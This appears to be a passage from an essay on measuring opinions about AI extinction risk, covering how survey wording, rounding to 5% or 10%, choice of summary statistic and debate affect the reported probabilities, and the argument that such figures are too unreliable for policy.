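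How small the movement was depends on the measure. If a sceptic at 0.10% and a worried participant at 25% had trusted each other as much as themselves, they would have met in the middle. In percentage points, the midpoint is about 12.5%. The worried group's median moved about 40% of the way there, and the sceptics' barely moved. In odds, the two start at 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, and the midpoint by ratio is about 1 to 55, or 1.8%. On this scale, the sceptics' median moved 6% of the way and the worried group's moved 10%. By either measure, neither side treated the other as an equally good judge.

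The study makes it less likely that the two sides had just misunderstood each other. At the end, the Forecasting Research Institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, that killing every last person is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics also listed most of the worried group's arguments. But a reader who commented on the Institute's summary noticed that they left out the first one, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares made the same objection to Carlsmith's six steps, so the two sides may still misunderstand each other on this point.

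In his interview with Rodriguez, Karger said he saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tried this, so there is no evidence against it either.

### How much a consistent forecaster should expect to move

Forecasters whose estimates change little aren't necessarily stubborn. A consistent forecaster's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold in future, weighted by how likely they think each one is. So a consistent sceptic at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of their estimate one day exceeding 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

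One of the study's best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 percentage points on average, from 22.7 to 21.5.

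If one of the best pieces of evidence that people expect by 2030 would close only a twentieth of the gap, eight weeks of conversation could hardly close much more. Arguments can change a person's mind without new facts by pointing out a possibility they had overlooked, but most of the worried participants had spent years on the subject, and the sceptics had already taken part in the tournament.

### One evening at Harvard

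People who haven't thought much about AI risk may change their estimates more easily. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections and questions he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, the organisers asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

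The organisers could match the answers of 89 people who filled in both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but 54 of them (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Chose a higher range | Same range | Chose a lower range | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
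| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The median makes the audience's shift look larger than it was. Measured from the middle of each range, the median rose by 20 points, while the mean rose by about six, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumps a whole range once enough people cross a boundary. The ranges also hide some changes of opinion. Someone who went from 59% to 61% moved up a range, but someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, so the true share of people who kept exactly the same opinion is probably below 61%.

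Before the event, people who knew the arguments well and people who knew little of them gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the second group's estimates were higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* concludes that the event created this difference, and the matched before-and-after answers support that. People who know the least about the subject seem to hold their estimates least firmly. But two-fifths of those with a little familiarity didn't change their range, and the ten self-described experts are too few to show whether experts really tend to lower their estimates.

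The share of people who felt "very" or "completely" confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28% in about an hour, and those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. A confident respondent may therefore have formed both the estimate and the confidence that evening.

The event can't show what an ordinary audience would do. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of those who came are missing from the matched results. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the shift looks larger than it was. Only one speaker made the case, to people who had come to hear him. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper themselves, and although they report the limits openly, a second team would have had less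 at stake in the result.

The organisers repeated the survey straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. It may have faded once people thought of objections at home. A third survey a month later would show whether it did. Asking another audience the same questions before and after a lecture on an unrelated subject would show how much of the change comes from answering twice.

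### Feedback without debate

In-person discussion lets loud voices, reputations and the wish to please influence people's answers. The Delphi study of 24 AI risks avoided this by giving its 272 experts only anonymous, written feedback. They first answered in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their own ratings. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

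For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that nobody takes further measures, and once assuming that governments and companies take sensible, affordable ones. Their average probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe was 21.5% without further measures and 12% with them, so they did adjust their estimates when the assumptions changed.

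The main article of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the experts' final answers, but not how many of them revised their probabilities between rounds or by how much. It defines consensus only for the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The data are public, so others may be able to work out the changes if the files include every round.

Such an analysis would have to account for two problems. In the second and third rounds, the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers to save them work. An expert in a hurry could leave them unchanged, which would look like a stable opinion in the data. Also, 58 experts dropped out before the end. If people with unusual answers leave more often, the remaining answers move closer together without anyone changing their mind.

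Feedback also can't correct a bias that everyone shares. All three rounds used the same five levels, and splitting the probability evenly among them gives each 20%. If some experts started near that split because they were unsure, the charts in the next round would have shown them that others had answered similarly.

### Asking a panel at intervals

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer to asking again without a debate, because nobody tries to persuade its members between surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), this may help separate changes of opinion from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence. For catastrophe, only separating opinion changes from noise is realistic in the near future, since nobody will know for decades which response was best. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger said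 he wants the Institute to build a record of beliefs about existential risk, similar to the surveys that have asked professional forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s.

That record would require the panel to answer the same catastrophe question at least twice. The Institute asked about an AI catastrophe again in late spring 2026, but doesn't appear to have published two answers to that question from the same panel members.

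Separating noise from real changes of mind takes at least three answers from each person. Suppose panel members answer the same question three times, six months apart. Each answer contains some chance error with variance *n*, and real changes of mind add variance *d* every six months. The variance of the changes between consecutive surveys is then 2*n* + *d*, and the variance of the changes between the first and third surveys is 2*n* + 2*d*. If the first figure is 10 and the second is 12, then *d* = 2 and *n* = 4. Chance error would account for 8 of the 10, so most of the movement between consecutive surveys would be noise.

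The calculation assumes that chance errors in one survey are unrelated to those in the next, and that a person's real changes of opinion in one half-year don't predict those in the next. If people remember their last answer and repeat it, the errors carry over and the noise looks smaller than it is. This is less likely with six months between surveys than with an hour. When probabilities differ by factors of ten or a hundred, the analyst should use their logarithms, or a few people with high estimates will decide the result.

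### Settled beliefs or reluctance to change a number

People who move little may have settled beliefs, or they may dislike revising a number that they have already given.

The first explanation has good support. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments better tended to change their answers less. In the 2023 study, participants could state the other side's case and still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader views about the world, which few people give up in eight weeks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more.

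Reluctance to change an answer could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 20% has more to lose by changing their answer than a newcomer does. The worried participants were in the study because others thought they would present one side clearly, which may have discouraged them from changing sides. Both groups also said they would learn a lot about the risk from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume their peers had seen new evidence, but they may also be deferring to the group.

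A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the sceptics in the study could change their estimates more easily than the other side could. He thought a superforecaster could go from 0.1% to 2% or 3% without losing much personally, while people who work on AI safety see their work as among the most important in history. He therefore took the sceptics' failure to move as a strong sign that the arguments weren't good enough. But superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgement to protect, and they might feel that a sudden rise to 3% would put it at risk.

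In the 2023 study, ten of the eleven sceptics entered a new number, which counts against simple reluctance to do so. Their individual answers also suggest that their settled views were less precise than their numerical estimates. The sceptics' final estimates still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000. A sceptic can multiply their estimate by ten and remain a sceptic, because both figures mean "very unlikely" to them.

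One sceptic may have moved a good deal before the debate began. All eleven sceptics had given extinction by AI less than 1% in 2022, but at the start of the new study one of them put existential catastrophe at 3%. The new outcome was slightly broader, since it also included a collapse of civilisation lasting a million years, and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. Either change could explain the higher figure, or this person may simply have given a different number the second time.

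The next study could help separate the two explanations by showing a random half of participants their earlier answers when it asks them again. If beliefs are settled, both halves should give nearly the same numbers as before. If people are reluctant to change their numbers, those who don't see their earlier answers should give numbers further from their old ones, especially when months have passed and they no longer remember what they said. A survey could also test the effect of an audience by letting teammates see the revised answers of some randomly chosen participants and keeping the rest private.

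## Round numbers and the step from answers to a headline figure

A sceptic who could raise their estimate tenfold and still call themselves a sceptic isn't using the number very precisely. Most people show similar imprecision by answering in round numbers. Researchers give 5% or 10% far more often than 6% or 8%, so survey answers cluster on a few values, which statisticians call heaping. Rounding changes each answer only a little, but it can strongly affect summary figures, especially the median.

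### Where the answers pile up

The shares that Grace and colleagues report for 2023 allow a rough estimate of the heap at 5%. On the question about the long-run impact of advanced AI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 38% gave at least 10%, so about 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%. Hardly anyone chooses 6%, 7%, 8% or 9% for something so uncertain, so roughly a fifth of all respondents probably typed exactly 5%. The question asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, which encourages multiples of five, so the heap may be smaller on other questions.

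For the questions about extinction or disempowerment, heaping shows up in the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of answers, from the lower quartile to the upper. In both 2022 and 2023, this range was 19 percentage points for the general wording and 29 points for the loss-of-control wording. The 2022 groups had only about 150 people each, so if the answers were spread smoothly, the ranges should have differed by a few points between years. They match because the quartiles fall on heaps, most likely at 1% and 20% for the general wording and at 1% and 30% for loss of control. For 2024, Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25% and a median of 10%.

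Answers also cluster at zero. The 5th percentile of answers to the general wording in 2023 was 0%, so at least 60 or so of the 1,321 respondents must have entered zero or something very close to it.

### What a round answer stands for

In 2010, the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans that asks for the percentage chance of various events. Most answers were multiples of five, though people made finer distinctions near 0% and 100%. Manski and Molinari proposed using all of a person's answers to judge how coarsely that person rounds, then treating each answer as a range instead of a point. If someone only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100%, their 50% could stand for anything between 25% and 75%. If someone has also answered 3% and 62%, their 50% probably means something close to 50%.

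The researcher survey would suit this method because many respondents also gave probabilities for when machines will master various tasks. If a respondent rounds to the nearest five, an answer of 5% means anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and 10% means anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. Two people whose real estimates are 7.4% and 7.6% would then answer 5% and 10%.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer 50% mean "fifty-fifty" in the sense of having no idea. If 10 out of 100 respondents did this on a question about extinction, their answers would contribute five percentage points to the mean.

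Some people who answer 50% do mean it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former AI company staff, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. Taken literally, the comparison is a precise estimate, but people also use it when they can't tell which way something will go. Irving has worked in the field for years, so he has probably thought about the number, but a survey would record the same 50% from someone who hadn't.

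Data cleaning can hide how rough an answer was. When a participant in the 2023 survey typed "<20", Grace and colleagues changed it to 20. This is a reasonable way to save an answer, but it records the person's upper limit as their estimate. The same rule would have changed "<1" to 1 for anyone who typed it to get around a whole-number scale.

### Why the median jumps

Because so few people answer between 5% and 10%, the median is rarely a number like 7%. It is 5% when fewer than half of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% when more than half do. In 2023, more than half (51%) answered 10% or more only for the loss-of-control wording, so only that version had a median of 10%.

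A few respondents can therefore change the headline figure. Of the 661 researchers who got the loss-of-control wording, about 340 answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen from 10% to 5%. Doubling the median for the general wording would have taken about 40 of the 1,321 researchers answering 10% instead of 5%, which would have raised the mean by only 0.15 percentage points. If AI Impacts asked 661 different researchers with the same mix of views the loss-of-control question, the median would fall below 10% about one time in four.

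The same thing probably happened in 2024, when the median for the general wording doubled. By Portfolio's figures, the mean rose by only about an eighth, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% across all three wordings combined rose by about four points, to 51%. That may well be a real increase in concern, but it is much smaller than a doubling.

The median can also hide a larger change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers giving at least 10% to an extremely bad long-run outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. The share giving at least 10% rose by four points the following year on the questions about extinction or disempowerment, which was enough to double the median.

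Statisticians who work with grouped data often use an interpolated median, which spreads each heap of identical answers over the range it probably represents. On the long-run question in 2023, 42.2% of respondents answered below 5% and about 19.8% answered 5%. The median respondent is therefore 7.8 percentage points into the 19.8-point heap, or 39% of the way through it. If the heap covers 2.5% to 7.5%, the interpolated median is 2.5 + 0.39 × 5, or about 4.5%.

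The table applies the same method to the other questions, assuming that a fifth of respondents answered 5% and another fifth answered 10%.

| Question | Share giving at least 10% | Published median | Interpolated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, 2023 | 38% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, 2023 | 41% | 5% | 5.3% |
| General wording, 2023 | 47% | 5% | 6.8% |
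| Loss-of-control wording, 2023 | 51% | 10% | 7.9% |
| All three wordings, 2024 | 51% | 10% | 7.8% |

By this estimate, the loss-of-control wording raised the median by about one percentage point, and the median also rose by about one point between 2023 and 2024. If the heaps were half as large as assumed, both differences would be about two points. In either case, "5% or 10%" overstates both differences.

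Heaping at round numbers also makes small slips in wording matter. Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart label says "10% or higher". The label must be right, because if 51.4% of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median would have been above 10%, which it was not. The two phrases would give nearly the same share if answers were spread smoothly, but here they differ by everyone who answered exactly 10%. IFLScience quoted the "greater than" sentence and also called the median of 5% the "mean prediction", although the mean was three times as high. Gizmodo reported a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combines the event from the loss-of-control wording with the median from the general wording.

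### Four summaries of the same answers

Suppose nine people give these probabilities of extinction by AI: 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. A report could summarise them by the mean, the median, the share who gave at least 10%, or the geometric mean of odds.

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, an analyst divides each probability *p* by 1 − *p* to get the odds, multiplies all *n* people's odds and takes the *n*th root. If the result is *o*, the combined probability is *o* / (1 + *o*). This method works with ratios, as a logarithmic scale does.

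The table shows what happens to each summary when one person's answer changes.

| Change to the nine answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.2% | 5% | 6.9% | 44% |
| One person says 10% instead of 5% | 20.8% | 10% | 7.5% | 56% |
| The highest answer is 99% instead of 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 8.9% | 44% |
| The lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 20.2% | 5% | 3.3% | 44% |
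| The lowest answer is 0% | 20.2% | 5% | 0% | 44% |
| The analyst leaves out the lowest answer | 22.8% | 7.5% | 11.3% | 50% |

Differences between very low answers barely change the mean, but answers near 0% or 100% strongly affect the geometric mean of odds. A single answer of 0% makes it 0%, however worried the other eight people are, and a single answer of 100% makes it 100%. If the answers include both, it is undefined.

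The analyst therefore has to replace the zeros, as in a test on a logarithmic scale, or leave them out. Counting the person who said 0% as 0.1% gives 6.9%, counting them as 0.0001% gives 3.3%, and leaving them out gives 11.3%. Leaving zeros out removes the most sceptical people from the sample and so raises every summary in the table. The median and the share above a threshold can be calculated without replacing or removing zeros.

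The right summary depends on its purpose. If you believed that one of the nine people was right but had no idea which, you would give each answer a weight of one ninth, so your own probability should be the mean. If you believed instead that all nine had roughly the same evidence and erred by some factor up or down, the geometric mean would make more sense, because an answer ten times too high would cancel one ten times too low. For extinction by AI, neither assumption fits very well. The respondents disagree about how the world works, which favours the mean, but some of the tiny probabilities and some of the 50% answers are probably bad guesses. The median better describes a typical respondent, and the share above a threshold better shows how common serious concern is.

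### What one number hides in the tournament

The answers in the persuasion tournament show a spread that a whole-number scale would hide. About 160 participants gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, answered exactly 0. Among the rest, the lowest answer was about 1 in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. The middle 90% of answers ran from about 1 in 1 million to 37%, and the median was about 1%.

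The geometric mean of odds for the same answers is about 0.4% if the zeros are left out and about 0.1% if each zero is counted as one in a quadrillion. The arithmetic mean is much higher, at 22 times the geometric mean when the forecasts are converted to risks per year. This gap between two defensible averages is larger than the eightfold gap between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

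On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, more than half of the answers merge into one clump near zero. A logarithmic scale separates them, but it can't show zero, and it gives a lot of room to differences that would hardly affect any decision, such as the one between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 billion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* plots the researchers' answers on a logarithmic scale, with everything at or below 0.1%, including the zeros, on the bottom edge.

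Hanania concludes from the tournament experts' forecasts and the 2024 researcher survey that the field "can't agree on anything", so an outsider can't simply defer to the experts. He is right that there is no consensus on a number. But the 2024 quartiles also show that about three-quarters of the researchers who replied gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 1% chance, which most people would consider alarming. One of Hanania's readers commented that chances of 2% and 17% would call for very similar policies. On that view, much of the disagreement among the researchers matters little in practice, but the disagreement between someone at 2% and a superforecaster at 1 in 1 million matters a great deal. A government couldn't tell from a mean or a median which kind of disagreement it was dealing with.

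### What to publish

Researchers can help readers most by publishing the full distribution of answers, with a count for each common one. Separate bars for 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% show whether the median is at the edge of a cluster of identical answers. If the answers span many orders of magnitude, the report should include charts on both linear and logarithmic scales.

Anyone can already draw these charts for the 2023 survey using the published responses and the open code from AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Published data should include the answers as people typed them, so that others can see where "<20" was changed to 20.

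A report should give the exact question along with the mean, the median, the quartiles and the share of respondents beyond each of at least two thresholds, and say correctly whether each share means "at least" or "more than" the threshold. If it uses a geometric mean, it should say how the analyst handled zeros and show the result for at least one other choice. Comparisons between wordings or years should use the mean or these shares, since a change in the median may come from a handful of people.

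A short version for the general wording in 2023 could read: "We asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Of those who answered, 47% gave at least 10%, about a quarter gave 1% or less, and at least one in twenty gave zero. Many people rounded their answers, so the median could represent any value from about 2.5% to 7.5%."

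## Whether an answer reports a belief or creates one

Treating an answer of 5% as rounded from a number between 2.5% and 7.5% assumes that the respondent had a more exact number in mind. Some respondents did, but others may have had only a feeling that extinction is unlikely, or no opinion until they were asked. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long argued about whether people who state values, prices or political opinions had them in mind beforehand or formed them when asked, and their theories make different predictions about answers to questions on AI risk.

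### Reporting, translation and construction

The simplest theory is that people report a probability they already hold, with some error because they round, misread or mistype. If so, asking in several ways and averaging the answers gives a better estimate of what they believe.

Another possibility is that people have a rough sense of what is more or less likely, but no number, and turn that sense into a number on whatever scale the survey gives them. The same sense can then become 5% on one scale and 1 in 1 million on another.

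According to the most sceptical theory, called construction, people hold no opinion until someone asks. They then build an answer from what comes to mind, such as a film, a headline or the previous question.

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* describes a similar range for values. At one end, people have already worked out what they want, and a researcher only has to ask. At the other, they have a few basic values and must derive an answer to each new question. In between, they have stable views on some parts of an issue but not the whole.

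The case that an answer creates a belief comes largely from gambling experiments. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes one that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one.

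If these players had a fixed preference, they should have shown the same one when choosing between bets as when pricing them. Slovic's explanation is that people who must answer in money focus more on the amounts of money in the bet, because those match the form of the answer. When later experiments replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. A "1 in X" question about extinction may shift people's attention in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

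The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman applied the idea of construction to opinion polls in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They proposed that most people carry conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on the ones most on their minds at that moment. Someone can therefore give different answers in March and June without having changed their mind.

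Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003) how a number people invent when asked can look like a settled one. They asked business students whether they would buy various items at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the item. The arbitrary digits changed how much students offered, but nearly all of them still ranked the items sensibly, offering more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

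None of these works is about the probability of a disaster, and a price can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. But the gambling research gives a reason to expect that people also construct forecasts of extinction when asked. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated the reversals in markets where people repeated their decisions, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency, whereas forecasters of extinction never see a result.

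### What each theory predicts

| | Reporting | Translation | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new answer format | Small, random differences | Large shifts in level | Large shifts, above all when the format brings new examples to mind |
| The same question again | Answers scatter around one value | Similar answers in the same format | Answers depend on what people have recently seen or discussed |
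| The ranking of risks | The same in every format | The same in every format | Sensible within one survey, but may change with the method |
| People who have thought about the subject | Less scatter around the same average | Smaller shifts, because they already have a number | Steadier answers, because they have more to draw on |

The 600,000-fold drop in the college graduates' stated probability of extinction by AI rules out simple reporting for that group, because ordinary errors would have pushed some answers up and others down by modest amounts. Even if the graduates did hold a belief and one of the formats distorted it, a distortion that large would leave almost nothing of the belief in the number. The drop doesn't show whether they translated an existing belief or constructed a new one, because they got a new scale and a list of rare events together.

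The differences of a few percentage points among AI researchers are compatible with all three theories, because every version used the same percentage scale.

Repeated answers are harder to interpret. The worried participants and the sceptics barely changed their answers in eight weeks, as people with settled beliefs would, but most of the people at Harvard who knew only a little about the arguments raised theirs in one evening. They may have constructed new answers from the fresh material, or they may have learned in the ordinary way.

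Steady answers from people who know the subject could also have started arbitrarily. Someone may have made up 10% at a dinner ten years ago, defended it ever since, and now report it faithfully. On a smaller scale, Ariely and his co-authors found that people's later answers stayed consistent with a first answer influenced by two random digits.

When the format changed, the graduates' answers fell sharply, but AI's share of their figure for extinction from all causes stayed about the same. This is good evidence for translation, but both formats asked for a number. The casino experiment suggests that people's ranking of two things can reverse when they choose between them instead of giving each a number, and Slovic reports an even larger reversal in a question about road safety. When asked to choose between two programmes, 67% of people preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost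 per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

A poll asking whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction might therefore produce a different ranking from a poll asking for the probability of each. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI about five times the extinction probability of nuclear weapons, yet in the end they allocated more of a hypothetical budget to reducing nuclear risk than AI risk. These answers may be consistent, since the forecasters may have thought the money would achieve more against nuclear risk, or had in mind nuclear wars that kill many people but not everyone.

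### The 5% of people who had hardly thought about it

The researcher survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest option was "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this". "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, people who chose either of these options gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

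Katja Grace correctly uses the matching 5% to show that worried volunteers aren't producing the headline figure. But some of these respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject, so it is unclear where their 5% came from. They may share their colleagues' judgement because anyone who builds AI systems has seen them fail. Or 5% may be a default answer that people give when something seems unlikely but too serious to call impossible.

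Several results look like default answers, besides the cluster at exactly 5%. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives medians on the five-outcome question for seven overlapping groups: people in industry, people in academia, people from three regions of undergraduate study, people who had thought more about the issue, and people who had thought less. In all seven groups, the median was 5% for "extremely bad" and 20% for "neutral", and 20% is what each outcome gets if a person splits 100% evenly among the five. The medians for explosive technological progress were also the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, at 20% and 80%.

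Other results count against the idea that people say 5% by default for any frightening and unlikely event. The college graduates put the chance of extinction by AI at 2% when answering in percentages, and American adults put it at about 15%. Machine learning researchers surveyed by Zhang's team in 2019 gave 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

Because so many people answer exactly 5%, two groups having the same median is also weak evidence that they share an opinion. Researchers who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America both had a median of 5% on the five-outcome question. On the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% for the Asia group and 5% for the North America group. Hardly anyone answers 9%, so the median of 9% among people who had thought a lot means that almost exactly half of them answered 10% or more.

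Seeing how the whole distribution changes with prior thought would help, but Grace and colleagues published conflicting figures on this. One table shows that 71% of people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Another shows a median of 5% for both groups. If both tables use the same groups, one must be wrong, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% has a median above 10%.

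The 71% figure also doesn't fit the survey's overall result, in which about 1,030 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If 71% were right, about 790 of them would be among the 1,113 people who had thought a lot, and about 210 among the 621 who had thought little (34%). That would leave about 30 among the other 970 or so respondents, or 3%, at most a tenth of the share in either other group. The 71% is probably a mistake.

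The preprint cites that table as evidence that experience with such risks doesn't lower people's answers. The peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) makes the same argument. The medians of 5% and 9% on the direct question still support it, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 34% and 71%.

AI Impacts could test whether 5% is a default answer by also asking about a risk of roughly known size, such as the chance that an asteroid kills a tenth of humanity within 100 years, which astronomers put far below 1%. If people who have hardly thought about AI also give 5% for the asteroid, their 5% for AI means little. If they give nearly zero for the asteroid, they are at least telling the two risks apart.

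Until someone tries this, the exact figure of 5% looks more like a conventional answer than a finding, at least for people who had never considered the question. The higher answers from people who already had a view are better evidence of what researchers believe.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government must be able to explain where a probability came from if it uses that probability to limit people's freedom. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would burden particular companies and users, who could fairly ask for the reasoning.

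They see two ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does. Extinction by AI has no similar cases, and we can learn little about losing control of a superintelligent machine from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. The other is to work from a reliable theory, which AI also lacks. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any they have seen, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency.

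That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread in the persuasion tournament, where a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more. Even among superforecasters, a quarter said 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave estimates too close to zero to tell apart on the chart.

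Wording effects play only a small part in their argument. They remark that the tournament might have produced different numbers if the questions had been framed differently, but they don't develop the point. The graduates' experiment, published in the tournament report they discuss, would have been far stronger evidence for their position.

They also argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whose forecast to trust, because nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, the better forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of a better logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and about a trillion to be as sure of a better Brier score.

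These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, and luck in which events each gets hides the small difference in skill. If both judged the same events, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. If every event had a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance would look suspicious even sooner, because if 1% were right, 300 such forecasts in a row would pass without an event only 5% of the time.

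Researchers can detect the habit if they collect enough questions about rare events, as Ezra Karger hopes to do with lightning and bee stings. The better objection is that someone who is excellent at judging the risk of a bee sting may have no special skill at judging the risk from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. AI researchers and forecasters may have entered their fields partly because they think AI will change the world. Scoring could also push answers up, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer answering near the top of their range. Scoring can't explain the tournament's figures for 2100, because the Institute collected those without rewarding accuracy.

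One of Grace's two defences of the survey in the AI Impacts FAQ is that even rough answers can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This defence works, but mainly because of the researchers who have views of their own. A default 5% from someone who can't remember thinking about the subject isn't evidence of worry. Grace doesn't claim more precision than this, and says the numbers are a reason for dedicated analysis more than for acting on the exact figures.

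She also argues that governments are already guessing. Whether they should speed up a technology or regulate it depends on how large its benefits and harms will be, so refusing to estimate the risk only hides the guess. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies shouldn't also be good if the risk is high. The reader also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate it. They had already answered part of this by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a political principle, and better survey methods wouldn't settle it.

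They largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of giving probabilities for unique events, and say their complaint is that these particular forecasts have no solid basis. But they also treat such numbers as meaningful when it suits them. They write that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimistic, which puts an optimist's figure at around 0.015%.

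The last defence is that specialists' answers may be stable even if the public's are not. Grace and colleagues say that researchers' expertise and training with numbers might reduce the effect seen among the graduates, which is plausible but untested. Karger claims less. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to ask about very small probabilities, and that applies to asking specialists too.

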